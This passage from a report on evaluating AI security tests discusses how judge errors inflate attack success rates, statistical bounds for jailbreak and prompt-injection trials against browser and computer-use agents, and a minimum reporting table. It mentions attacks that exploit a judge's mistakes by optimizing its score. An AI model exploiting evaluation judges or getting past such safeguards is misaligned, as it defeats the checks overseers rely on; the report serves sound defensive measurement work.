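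For example, one team found that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of avoiding harm for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. Judges can also count an attack as successful when it got nothing useful from the model. A suffix of random characters may make a model produce nonsense that the judge labels as compliance. The judge for Generation Exploitation flagged answers that consisted only of special markers, so its developers had to filter them out.

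Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 200 harmless answers 87% of the time. A model that never failed could then appear to fail in most scenarios. An attack that optimizes the judge's score will also exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened with the repeated strings in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Testers should read the flagged answer in every scenario counted as broken, or check the outcome directly, for example whether the agent sent the email.

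For a rate per attempt, reading a sample is enough. Suppose a judge flags 600 of 10,000 answers, for a measured ASR of 6%. The testers read 100 random flagged answers and find that 40 are real successes. They also read 200 random unflagged answers and find one success that the judge missed. Their corrected estimate is

600 × 0.40 + 9,400 × 0.005 = 287 successes

or about 2.9%. The second term is very uncertain, because one miss in 200 is compatible with anything from about one to 260 missed successes in total. Reading more unflagged answers would narrow this range. The readers should not see the judge's verdicts, and they need a written definition of success, since people also disagree about what counts as harmful.

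### What small tests leave open

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3%. So 100 trials without a success show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3%. For n trials the limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

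Repeated attempts at the same scenario provide less evidence than the independent trials this formula assumes. Anthropic's September test of browser agents had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Without safeguards, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, all within ten scenarios. Had those successes been spread at random over all the attempts, they would have reached about 26 scenarios. With the strongest safeguards on, no attempt succeeded. Treating this as 1,100 independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.27% on the success rate. Counting each scenario once gives 2.7%, a safer limit on the share of similar scenarios that ten such attempts would break. Both figures apply only to attacks like those tested, which red teamers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

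The February computer-use figures are also imprecise because they come from only 14 scenarios. Attacks broke 11 of them without safeguards (95% confidence interval 49% to 95%) and eight with safeguards (29% to 82%). Because both tests used the same scenarios, testers can compare the results more precisely by counting the scenarios whose outcome changed. If three changed and the safeguards made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three changed in the safeguards' favor, so that result alone is weak evidence. But the safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate in all six model configurations that Anthropic tested, so they probably help.

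Averages can also hide differences that are large enough to detect. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall ASRs in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, Opus had an ASR of 60% (confidence interval 36% to 80%), while GPT-5.4 had 7% (1% to 30%). For a company whose product resembles that scenario, those results matter more than the average.

### A minimum report

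To interpret any of these tests, a reader needs the number of cases, confidence limits, and results for an undefended model under the same attack. The table lists the minimum additional information needed for each kind of test.

| Test | Results | Conditions to state |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Clean accuracy and robust accuracy | Budget r and how it measures distance; attacks, steps and restarts |
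| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts; share of scenarios broken; FPR on ordinary inputs; ordinary tasks completed | Attacker's access, feedback and cost; judge's error rates |
| Membership inference | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on the most exposed records, or on canaries that imitate them | Access to scores or labels; number of reference models |
| Extraction of training data | Exact and near matches, by number of attempts | How testers chose the passages; rule for a near match |
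| Differentially private training | Claimed ε and δ beside the audited lower bound on ε | What counts as one record; confidence level; highest bound the audit could have given |
| Poisoning | ASR by number of poisoned records; clean accuracy | Attacker's knowledge of the defense; number of training runs |
| Copying | Accuracy and fidelity of the copy, by number of queries | Cost and number of accounts |

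### Convergence and retesting

Testers can check that an attack has converged by doubling the number of attempts until the success rate stops rising, as they do with the number of steps. Luo and Han's plain requests had not quite converged, since their average ASR rose from 34.33% with 36 queries to 36.83% with 80.

A flat curve shows only that the attack tested is unlikely to succeed more often with more attempts. Before Gray Swan strengthened Shade, its ASR on computer use against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was 0%, even after 200 attempts. The stronger version succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios. A claim of robustness is therefore more convincing if success rates have leveled off for several attackers with different methods, including people.

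Testers should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards change, and when a stronger attack appears. This includes small changes in settings. Anthropic's September card reports that some earlier results labeled "without thinking" came from models that were thinking, because a default setting had changed. If the benchmark or the judge changes, testers should also rerun the older models so that their results can be compared with the new ones. If testers save every prompt, answer and verdict, they can correct a judging error later without repeating the attack.
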